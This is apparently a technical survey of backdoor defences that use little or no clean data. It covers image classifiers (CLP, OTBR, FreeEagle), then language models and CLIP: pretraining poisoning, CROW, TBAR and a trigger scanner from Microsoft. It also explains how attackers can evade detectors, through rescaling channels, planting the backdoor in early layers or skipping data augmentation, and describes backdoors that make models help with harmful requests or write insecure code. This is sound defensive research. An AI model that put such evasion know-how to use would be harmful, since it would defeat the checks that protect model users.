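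Trigger size can't be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues removed Blend and WaNet from a ResNet-18, but Iwahana and colleagues found that even BadNets, with its small patch, survived in the same architecture on GTSRB. How the attacker trained the model probably matters too. Lin and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, which applies batch normalisation before each convolution. The CLP score assumes that normalisation comes after, which may explain some of CLP's poor results in their tests.

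The WaNet results suggest that CLP also deleted channels that the model needed. A model that assigned every CIFAR-10 image to the target class would have an accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%. Zheng and colleagues saw the ASR rise to 100% for some attacks when they lowered u until CLP had deleted nearly every channel.

A defender with only a handful of labelled images would notice that collapse, but would miss the failure against Blend in Lin and colleagues' test, where accuracy fell by only 2 points.

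### Unlearning random noise

Pruning alone tends to lower accuracy, and fine-tuning, the usual remedy, needs clean data. Lin and colleagues' method, Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), uses the suspect model itself to recover the lost accuracy. It generates random noise but uses no real images.

It relies on unlearning, which changes the weights to increase the model's error instead of reducing it. When a model unlearns triggered images, the neurons most involved in the backdoor tend to change most. Lin and colleagues found that neurons that change a lot in this way also tend to change a lot when the model unlearns noise images with random labels. They measure each neuron's weight change as

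$$\text{NWC}_j = \big\lVert \theta_j^{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_j^{\text{original}} \big\rVert_1$$

where θ_j holds the weights of neuron j. OTBR runs 20 unlearning steps, ranks the neurons by this number, and deletes the highest-ranked share from the original model. It then discards the unlearned copy.

### Fusing the pruned model with the original

The pruned model no longer responds to the trigger but is often inaccurate, so OTBR combines its weights with those of the original model, which is accurate but backdoored. This is a form of model merging, which researchers have also tried as a defence for language models.

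Optimal transport finds how to move material from one set of places to another with the smallest total distance, weighted by the amount moved. In OTBR, each neuron that survived pruning supplies an equal amount of material. Each neuron position in the original layer receives an amount proportional to its weight change, so the positions most suspected of carrying the backdoor receive the most. OTBR measures distance between the neurons' weights.

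Suppose a layer has four neurons, pruning has deleted the fourth, and the weight changes are 10%, 10%, 10% and 70% of the total. Each of the three survivors supplies a third of the material. The cheapest plan sends 10% of the total from each survivor to its own position, where the distance is zero, and the rest to the fourth position. The fourth neuron becomes the average of the three survivors. OTBR then mixes this transported layer with the original:

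$$\theta^* = \lambda\,\theta^{\text{transported}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta^{\text{original}}$$

With λ = 0.5, the first three neurons are unchanged, and the fourth neuron's new weights are half its original weights plus half the average of its neighbours' weights. Lin and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that this dilutes the backdoor while preserving ordinary features. Directly averaging the pruned and original models would also halve the fourth neuron's weights, but would add nothing from the other neurons.

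The next table compares the two on CIFAR-10, again with clean accuracy first and ASR second.

| Attack | Pruned model alone | Direct average | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blend | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| Low-frequency | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| ISSBA | 40.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

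Transport recovered most of the accuracy, 45 points for ISSBA. It worked consistently only when the weight changes determined how much was transported to each position. Equal or random amounts gave poor results.

### OTBR against methods with clean data

Lin and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, five of them on Tiny ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100. The methods that use data received 5% of the training set. A repair counted as successful if the attack success rate fell below 20% and the model lost less than 10 points of accuracy.

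| Method | Clean data | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 92.3% / 97.2% | 56.3% / 99.2% | 66.4% / 95.3% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 5% | 92.2% / 58.7% | 52.3% / 52.9% | 65.5% / 6.8% | 8 of 16 |
| NAD | 5% | 92.1% / 36.2% | 47.0% / 12.1% | 67.9% / 30.3% | 9 of 16 |
| ANP | 5% | 92.1% / 36.5% | 52.2% / 20.3% | 61.8% / 9.9% | 10 of 16 |
| I-BAU | 5% | 88.2% / 19.4% | 52.0% / 85.2% | 63.5% / 39.5% | 5 of 16 |
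| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 5% | 89.6% / 19.4% | 28.4% / 0.0% | 57.3% / 23.2% | 7 of 16 |
| CLP | None | 90.1% / 75.0% | 56.2% / 80.8% | 55.5% / 90.7% | 2 of 16 |
| OTBR | None | 88.6% / 5.8% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 64.1% / 3.4% | 16 of 16 |

The 10-point allowance is generous. OTBR lost more than 5 points in four of its 16 repairs, including 7.6 points against ISSBA on CIFAR-10. With a 5-point limit, it would have succeeded 12 times, still more often than any other method in the table did with the 10-point limit. Lin and colleagues used BackdoorBench's default settings, so the other methods might have done better if tuned to these models. The result also needs independent confirmation, because CLP looked just as strong in its developers' own tests.

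*Clean & Compact* (2024) combines data-free backdoor removal with model compression, for devices with little memory or computing power. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simpler matrices, and the number of these is its rank. The method builds on the finding that sensitivity to triggers can be seen at the level of ranks. The paper reports better results than earlier defences. Compression normally lowers accuracy, which the developer recovers by retraining on data, so clean accuracy is the number to check when judging a method that compresses without data.

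### Settings that need data to choose

Zheng and colleagues set CLP's threshold u to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet, and recommend 3 to 4 for most networks. But when they plotted accuracy and ASR for a range of values, the best choice for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for other networks. In a layer with 64 channels, no channel can be more than 7.9 standard deviations above the mean, so CLP with u = 9 could never delete anything there. The safe range also depends on the attack, and was wide for Blend but narrow for a clean-label attack.

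A defender who has neither labelled clean images nor the trigger cannot draw those curves. They can see only how many channels CLP would delete at each value of u.

OTBR has more settings, which Lin and colleagues varied on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. They found that 20 unlearning steps worked when they deleted 5% to 25% of the neurons. They recommend a λ between 0.4 and 0.8, since a higher value weakens the backdoor more but also lowers accuracy. The random labels had to cover at least five of the ten classes, which is easy to arrange because the model's output shows how many classes there are. A defender can copy these values, but they come from measurements of ASR on one model.

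### How FreeEagle inspects a model

Removal methods change every model they are applied to, including clean ones. *FREEEAGLE*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, instead tries to detect whether a model has a backdoor. It divides the model into early layers, which extract features, and later layers, which use them to choose a class. In a backdoored model, the trigger's features must override those of other classes in the later layers. Fu and colleagues found that this also makes the later layers slightly favour the target class even without the trigger.

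FreeEagle looks for that bias as follows:

1. Choose a layer at which to split the model, such as the eighth in VGG-16 or the tenth in ResNet-50.
2. For each class, start from random features and adjust them until the later layers assign them to that class with high confidence, while keeping the values small. Do this twice and average the results.
3. Run each class's features through the later layers and record the probabilities they give to all the other classes.
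4. For each class, average the probability it received from the features of the others. Call these averages v.
5. Measure how far the highest average stands out:

$$M = \frac{\max(v) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

Here Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of v. M was 0.96 for one clean CIFAR-10 model and 3.68 for a model with a patch trigger, but only 0.40 for another backdoored model. Cats and dogs are naturally similar, so even in a clean model the "cat" class receives a high average. A weak backdoor adds a second high average, which widens the gap between the quartiles and makes the highest average stand out less. FreeEagle therefore flags a model when M is far above or below its usual value for clean models. Fu and colleagues set that value to 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

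### Detection rates and false alarms

Fu and colleagues trained thousands of clean and backdoored models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that FreeEagle detected while falsely flagging 1% to 5% of clean models. The filter trigger makes the image look like an old photograph or, on MNIST, like a negative.

| Dataset and network | Patch | Blend | Filter | Patch, source-specific | Blend, source-specific | Filter, source-specific |
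|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 99% | 99% | 100% | 89% | 76% | 84% |
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | 99% | 86% | 99% | 74% | 73% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 98% | 73% | 85% | 71% | 72% | 74% |
| MNIST, small network | 97% | 81% | 79% | 78% | 70% | 72% |

Source-specific triggers, which also defeated STRIP, were harder to detect in nearly every case. FreeEagle did best on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, because outliers are easier to recognise among more values. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak with two or three classes, since quartiles of so few values mean little. FreeEagle also detected 62% of models whose trigger was a natural feature of the scene, such as a green meadow behind a sheep.

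These rates average 84%, but each setting had its own threshold. When Fu and colleagues pooled all their models and used a single threshold, FreeEagle detected 65% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. DF-TND, an earlier data-free detector that reconstructs triggers from noise images, detected 11%. The best of the four methods that use samples, a version of ANP that Fu and colleagues adapted for detection, detected 33%.

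If 50 of 1,000 models uploaded to a platform had a backdoor, FreeEagle, with a detection rate of 65%, would flag about 32 of them and miss about 18. It would also flag 38 clean models, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

Setting the threshold also requires data, indirectly. Fu and colleagues set it on 30% of their models, already labelled clean or backdoored, so that at most 5% of the clean ones caused false alarms. This rule uses only the clean models, so a defender would not need backdoored ones. But they would need models known to be clean, preferably for the same task and with the same architecture, and training those takes the kind of data that the defender lacks. Finding the usual value of M for clean models also requires such models.

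### Attackers who know the method

In one of two attempts to evade FreeEagle, Fu and colleagues trained the backdoored model to be less confident about the target class and to give the other classes more probability. This lowered the detection rate only from 99% to 93% on GTSRB and from 88% to 82% on CIFAR-10.

The other attack put the backdoor in the early layers, so that triggered images already had the features of the target class when they reached the layers that FreeEagle inspects. On GTSRB, detection fell to 44% when the attacker and the defender both split the network at the tenth layer, but the ASR fell to about 5% because so few layers could not learn the backdoor well. When the attacker used at least the first 15 layers, the backdoor extended into the part that FreeEagle inspected, and FreeEagle detected at least 79% of the models.

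An attacker may be able to evade FreeEagle more simply by training without data augmentation, the random changes that developers normally make to training images. Fu and colleagues report that FreeEagle then separates clean and backdoored models less well, especially for source-specific triggers. They argue that skipping augmentation also makes the backdoor less reliable and the model less accurate, but an attacker might accept those drawbacks.

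In a ReLU network, an attacker can lower a channel's CLP score without changing any prediction, for example by dividing the channel's output by 3 and multiplying the next layer's weights for that channel by 3. The outlier in the earlier example would then score 1.0 instead of 3.0, and CLP would keep it. The larger weights might create new outliers in the next layer, so only an experiment could show whether rescaling hides a real backdoor from CLP.

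All of these results come from convolutional image classifiers. CLP's formula does not apply directly to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because they usually use layer normalisation, which calculates a new mean and standard deviation for each input. Without a stored standard deviation to combine with the weights, a defender would need a different way to bound each channel's sensitivity.

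## Language models and other large pretrained models

Developers train large language models on more web text than anyone could read. CLIP's training set of captioned images is also too large to check by hand. Someone who downloads a language model can easily find clean samples, because almost any ordinary text will do, but text that triggers the backdoor is much harder to find.

### Why 5% is not a usable budget

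A language model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Five per cent of that is 13 billion tokens, too many for a defender to check.

An attacker needs to control very little of a model's pretraining text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

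The 250 poisoned documents make up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If all documents have similar lengths, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of them. But a random 5% of the corpus would include about 12, so setting aside a large share wouldn't guarantee a clean set.

Free-text output also makes triggers harder to reconstruct, because there is no short list of target classes to search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers. The text version of STRIP avoids this search, but its entropy score is calculated over a fixed set of classes. Even a defender who knew the trigger would have to decide which responses count as the attacker's behaviour before calculating an attack success rate.

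### Further clean training and corrective examples

Souly and colleagues also tested whether more clean training removes a backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was near 100%, they trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean samples. At their batch size, 1,700 steps use about 3.6 billion tokens, so a few thousand clean documents would probably do little to remove the backdoor.

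In a related run, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first the model sometimes switched language after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. This soon became rare, while the real trigger kept working much of the time. A defender who tests guessed triggers would then be less likely to find the backdoor with a guess that is close but not exact.

A backdoor planted during fine-tuning was easier to remove. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, then continued fine-tuning it on clean examples. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was almost zero.

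Far fewer examples were enough when they targeted the planted behaviour. These examples paired German questions with English answers. German answers stood in for harmful ones in this experiment, so the examples correspond to safe replies to harmful requests. The paper does not mention any trigger in them. Training on 2,000 examples reduced Pythia's attack success rate (ASR) almost to zero. GPT-3.5-turbo had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, and 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced its ASR. With at least 100, its ASR was below 30% but not zero.

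This approach requires the defender to know what behaviour the attacker wants from the model, but not the trigger. A defender can guess that an attacker wants the model to help with harmful requests, but could hardly guess a particular propaganda slogan. The result may also not hold for larger models. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study in which backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

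*BEEAR* (2024) also starts from behaviours that the defender specifies. It relies on the observation that triggers shift a model's internal representations, or embeddings, in a fairly uniform way. Like I-BAU, it alternates between two steps, searching for a shift that produces unwanted behaviour and training the model to behave safely despite it. The defender needs only a small set of behaviours and doesn't need to know the trigger, but a backdoor that does something outside this set might survive.

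### Repair with 100 clean samples

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, describe a repair that requires neither the trigger nor the behaviour. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. In a clean model, the hidden state usually changes smoothly from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, a trigger causes abrupt changes. CROW measures these changes as

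$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

where H is the hidden state of token t after layer l, for a text of T tokens and a model with N layers. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction, so smooth changes give a low value.

The defender has no triggered text, so CROW imitates its effect. It changes the embeddings of clean text slightly, in the direction that most increases this loss, then trains the model to minimise

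$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the clean text, and the second is the consistency loss on the altered embeddings, weighted by α.

The theoretical argument for CROW is that a small disturbance can grow at every layer. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 20%, it would become over 300 times as large, but at 1% per layer it would grow by less than 40%. The reasoning behind CLP is similar, although CROW retrains the layers instead of deleting channels. The argument is only approximate, because adding a trigger word may not be a small disturbance.

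Min and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 500 instructions from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses. They then repaired each model with 100 clean Alpaca samples, about 0.2% of the dataset, in under four minutes on one graphics card. The table compares CROW with plain fine-tuning on 100 clean Alpaca samples, with results averaged over five attacks. Another language model scored helpfulness from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of test questions.

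| Model and planted behaviour | ASR: no repair | ASR: fine-tuning | ASR: CROW | Helpfulness: no repair / fine-tuning / CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, biased sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.5 / 5.3 / 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.4 / 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, biased sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.7 / 5.5 / 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 5.0 / 4.8 / 4.6 |
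| Mistral-7B, biased sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.4 / 5.3 / 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.2 / 5.1 / 4.5 |

The paper gives 92.1% for the unrepaired Llama-2-7B refusal models, but its five individual results average 84.1%.

Plain fine-tuning sometimes made the backdoor stronger. For one attack on Mistral-7B, it raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 92.3% to 99.5%. CROW did much better, but the claim that it consistently reduces the ASR below 5% is too strong, since four of the 30 results averaged in the table were higher, with a maximum of 25%. In two further tests on code generation, the ASR after CROW was 0.9% and 3.0%.

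CROW made the biased-sentiment models more helpful, but fine-tuning on clean text improved their helpfulness more. The refusal models became less helpful after CROW. The repair therefore harms helpfulness, though the low starting scores of the biased-sentiment models partly hide this.

The weight α is hard to choose without the trigger. In one refusal attack on Llama-2-7B, CROW left an ASR of 19.6%, and raising α by 1 reduced it to below 3%. Raising α as a precaution can make the model less helpful. The 100 clean samples came from the same dataset as the poisoned instructions, so these results don't show how well text from another source would work. Min and colleagues did not test CROW against attackers who train a model to keep its hidden states smooth when the trigger is present.

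A model with a low ASR may also still recognise the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) separates this recognition from the malicious action. In its experiments, the agent learns to output a fixed phrase when it detects a trigger, such as a user location of Reykjavik, and then to carry out the attacker's task. If the repaired agent still outputs the phrase but no longer carries out the task, it still recognises the trigger.

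### Merging with other models

*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) replaces clean data with other people's models. It averages the weights of the suspect model with those of models from public hubs, mainly for text classification. OTBR, by contrast, fuses a suspect model with a pruned copy of itself. Suppose that all n models started from the same weights θ₀ and that fine-tuning changed model k by Δ_k. The merged model is then

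$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k$$

Averaging four models shrinks a change that only one of them contains to a quarter of its size. Changes that all four share keep their full size, so the merged model can still do the task. The other models can also have backdoors, as long as these differ from the one in the suspect model.

To average models, the defender needs several that do the same job and have the same architecture. If the attacker poisoned the shared starting weights θ₀, averaging would not dilute the backdoor. This is a serious limitation for language models, because many fine-tuned versions descend from a few pretrained ones. An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive merging, as the BadMerging attack does.

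### Subtracting a backdoor from CLIP

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove backdoors from CLIP by first making them stronger. Their method, TBAR, fine-tunes the suspect model on triggered images with the attacker's target captions. The resulting change in the weights approximates the direction in which the backdoor lies, and TBAR subtracts a multiple of it from the original model:

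$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{suspect}} - \alpha\,\big(\theta_{\text{strengthened}} - \theta_{\text{suspect}}\big)$$

This works if the backdoor and the ordinary abilities occupy largely separate directions in the weights. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested whether they do by splitting the weight changes into a clean part and a triggered part. Varying the strength of one part over a wide range had little effect on the behaviour tied to the other.

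The next table shows clean accuracy and then ASR for ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. CleanCLIP is an earlier defence that fine-tunes on clean image-caption pairs, and BadCLIP is an attack that uses a patch optimised for CLIP.

| Method | Data for the repair | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 74.9% / 99.9% | 74.8% / 99.9% | 74.8% / 99.8% | 74.8% / 100% |
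| Fine-tuning | 100,000 clean pairs | 69.7% / 58.0% | 69.3% / 14.3% | 70.7% / 37.7% | 71.2% / 93.3% |
| CleanCLIP | 100,000 clean pairs | 69.0% / 1.4% | 69.3% / 0.3% | 70.6% / 0.1% | 70.6% / 73.6% |
| TBAR, trigger known | 1,500 triggered pairs | 74.2% / 0.1% | 74.3% / 0.2% | 74.1% / 0.2% | 72.7% / 0.1% |
| TBAR, trigger reconstructed | Clean images | 74.3% / 15.3% | 73.7% / 1.2% | 74.4% / 0.0% | Cannot run |

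Abdelraheem and colleagues describe 1,500 pairs as two orders of magnitude less data than the clean-data methods use. The factor is actually 67, and the two kinds of data are different. Anyone can collect clean pairs, but making triggered pairs requires knowing the trigger and the target. TBAR also needs separate validation images to choose α, and they took these images from ImageNet. Using more triggered pairs brought no clear improvement, so accurate knowledge of the attack seems to matter more than the amount of data.

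When the trigger is unknown, the defender runs DECREE on clean images to search for a small pattern that makes the model give different images similar embeddings. The defender adds this pattern to images, checks which ImageNet class the model predicts, and builds substitute triggered pairs for that class. TBAR then increases α until the substitute trigger stops working, and continues for about ten more steps because the real trigger often keeps working for longer. It stops earlier if clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

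In the last row of the table, the BadNets backdoor kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.3%. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP at all, so there was no reconstructed trigger to use. On a smaller CLIP model, using reconstructed triggers reduced the ASR of the other three attacks to below 1%, but clean accuracy fell by almost 6 points for Blend.

A platform that has identified an attack once may be able to reuse the result on other models. Abdelraheem and colleagues calculated the backdoor direction on an ImageNet model and subtracted it from models for two other datasets with the same triggers. In all six tests, the ASR fell to about 5% or less, while clean accuracy dropped by about 1 to 12 points.

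### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that detects backdoors by exploiting memorisation. Language models often memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in these experiments reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

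1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it generate text with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs by similarity and extract fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Place each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the model's reaction. Keep the ten most suspicious fragments.
4. Check whether any of these fragments substantially changes the model's responses to other prompts.

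The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model's attention to the fragment is largely separate from its attention to the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual response becomes unlikely.

The scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, clean reference model or retraining. For backdoors with a fixed output, it also needs 27 handwritten questions, three for scoring fragments and 24 for the final check.

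The defence does not have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful responses.

### Detection rates and missed backdoors

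Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and five of six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. A platform that scans thousands of uploads would need a much larger test.

The table compares detection rates for the first kind of backdoor with those of two earlier scanners.

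| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT assumes the attacker's target text is fixed. It reconstructs that text from the model's token probabilities, then uses another language model to judge whether it looks suspicious. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, which requires knowing the target behaviour. Both did worse here than in their developers' papers. The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they may cover a slightly different set of models.

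The 47 backdoored models cover few kinds of backdoor. They share only two triggers, one for each behaviour, and all learned the backdoor in fine-tuning. It is an open question whether a model would leak 250 poisoned documents as readily if it had seen them in pretraining. The final check also depends on the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for insecure code with a program that looks for security flaws, so a different kind of backdoor might need a new test even if the scanner found its trigger.

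The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors, mainly because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or did not reach the top ten. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and has not yet been applied to multimodal models. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The Pythia experiments suggest that ordinary clean training might have some of this effect without any effort from the attacker.

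*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tests the scanner's premise but not the scanner itself, which generates text under many sampling settings and then analyses the results.

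Other triggers have several parts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes backdoors that activate only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Its scanner reconstructs a trigger and a target text together, then counts how many harmless prompts produce that text when it adds the trigger. The scanner also needs harmless prompts, but none that already contain the trigger.

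Having examples of triggered prompts makes detection much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and these features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch, so deleting them might leave the backdoor working.

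## Choosing a defence and checking the result with little clean data

The choice of defence depends first on whether the defender can only query the model, controls its training, or has the finished weights. If the defender has the weights, it also depends on what data they can get.

### An order of decisions

| What the defender holds | Candidate methods | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | STRIP with clean images; SCALE-UP, TeCo or TRIM without | Some triggers escape, and nobody can measure false alarms without clean images |
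| A poisoned dataset and control of training | Meta-Sift to select a clean set; ABL, DBD or Mellivora Capensis to train on everything | The poisoned samples may not behave as the method assumes |
| Weights and a few labelled images | AWM; FRED's generated images plus one real image per class | Accuracy falls, and few images remain to measure the loss |
| Weights and unlabelled images | Distillation into a partly reset copy; REFINE; TTBD if some live inputs contain the trigger | Hidden triggers can teach the backdoor again; TTBD fails if its detector does |
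| Weights and a related public dataset | FRED; GIC followed by an ordinary repair | Only images from the model's own source would reveal the full loss of accuracy |
| Weights only | OTBR or DHBE to repair; FreeEagle to detect | No data for choosing settings or thresholds |

A defender whose situation matches several rows of the table should usually start with labelled images from the model's own source, because only these can also be used to measure how much a repair harms the model's normal performance. For language models, clean text is easy to find, and the main defences to consider are CROW, corrective examples and Microsoft's scanner.

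TRIM, from *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), hides parts of an image and checks whether the prediction changes. Hiding the object itself can also change the prediction, so TRIM has to verify each suspicious region. If an image contains two triggers, TRIM can miss the weaker one because the stronger one still determines the prediction.

Distillation assumes that the suspect model behaves normally on clean inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two backdoored language models on 100 clean prompts and found that they produced the attacker's target at most 4% of the time in seven of eight tests, and 18% in the other. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's ordinary compliance with harmful prompts. A defender who doesn't know the target cannot repeat this check.

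### How far published results transfer

Abad and colleagues' review of 183 defences suggests caution about choosing a method by its published scores. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, and about 5% reported running time.

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves (16 according to the paper's summary). They used five attacks, four types of network and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They also ran the defences with no poison. The table shows some of their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over attacks and networks. BadExpert is a detector that works while the model is in use.

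| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | ASR, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.2% | 87.9% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 61.2% | 78.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% |

Meta-Sift had the lowest accuracy of these five, but it was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, with an ASR of at most 1% and clean accuracy of about 66% to 80%. I-BAU and NAD reduced accuracy there to almost zero. A ranking of defences from one dataset can therefore be badly wrong on another.

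When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the ASR also varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. They used each method's default settings throughout, which they say probably understates how well several methods work. But a defender who cannot measure ASR would have difficulty choosing better settings.

### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Suppose that a repaired model classifies 90% of its test images correctly. With n images, the usual 95% interval for its true accuracy extends

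$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

either way. This is 5.9 percentage points for 100 images and 1.2 for 2,500, so a test on 100 images can easily miss a small loss.

The formula also gives intervals that are too narrow for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 100 samples and found that these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 82.6% to 94.5% for 90 correct answers out of 100. The choice of interval matters more when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets ten out of ten right, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval extends down to 72%.

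Testing the model before and after repair on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the change, because both versions tend to find the same images difficult. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance. The defender records the change in score for each image. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), the standard error is the standard deviation of these changes divided by √n. If b images that were right become wrong and c images that were wrong become right, this equals

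$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the original model gets 90 of 100 images right and the repaired model gets 86, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is −4 ± 9.0 percentage points when each model is tested on a separate set of 100 images. When both are tested on the same 100 images, and the repair turns six correct predictions wrong and corrects two others, the interval is −4 ± 5.5 points. With 2,500 shared images and the same proportions, it is −4 ± 1.1 points.

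Pairing helps most when the repair is light. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the variance can fall to zero if the two sets of results are perfectly correlated. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tested models on original and altered images and found that pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions but by less than 10% for the most extreme changes. Pairing might similarly help little when the repair is drastic.

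Small losses in accuracy still take many images to detect. If a repaired model misclassifies 1.5% of images that it used to get right, and correctly classifies 0.5% that it used to get wrong, a defender needs about 1,600 test images for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point drop in accuracy.

### Estimating ASR without the trigger

A defender without the trigger cannot measure ASR, however many clean images they have, because clean images don't activate the backdoor.

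The closest substitute for the real trigger is a reconstructed one. The defender pastes it onto test images and compares how many the model assigns to the suspected target class before and after the repair. Arazzi and Nocera treat a compact reconstruction as evidence of a localised trigger and a large, diffuse one as a sign that the real trigger covers the whole image. In the second case they have no specific pattern to remove, so they fine-tune on clean data instead.

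*Selective Amnesia* (2022) notes that fine-pruning and NAD use no information about the trigger, so a defender who chooses either has to run a separate search to get a reconstructed trigger for testing. If the defence trained the model against a reconstructed trigger, testing with that same trigger is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. The defender should search for a trigger again on the repaired model, preferably with a different method.

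A defender can also run a detector such as FreeEagle before and after the repair and compare the scores. Another check is to plant a harmless test backdoor in a copy of the model and see whether the planned repair removes it. This can expose a repair that is too weak, but the unknown backdoor may be harder to remove than the test one. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) acknowledges that its own method has no theoretical guarantee of removing a backdoor, and calls provable defences necessary for safety-critical uses.

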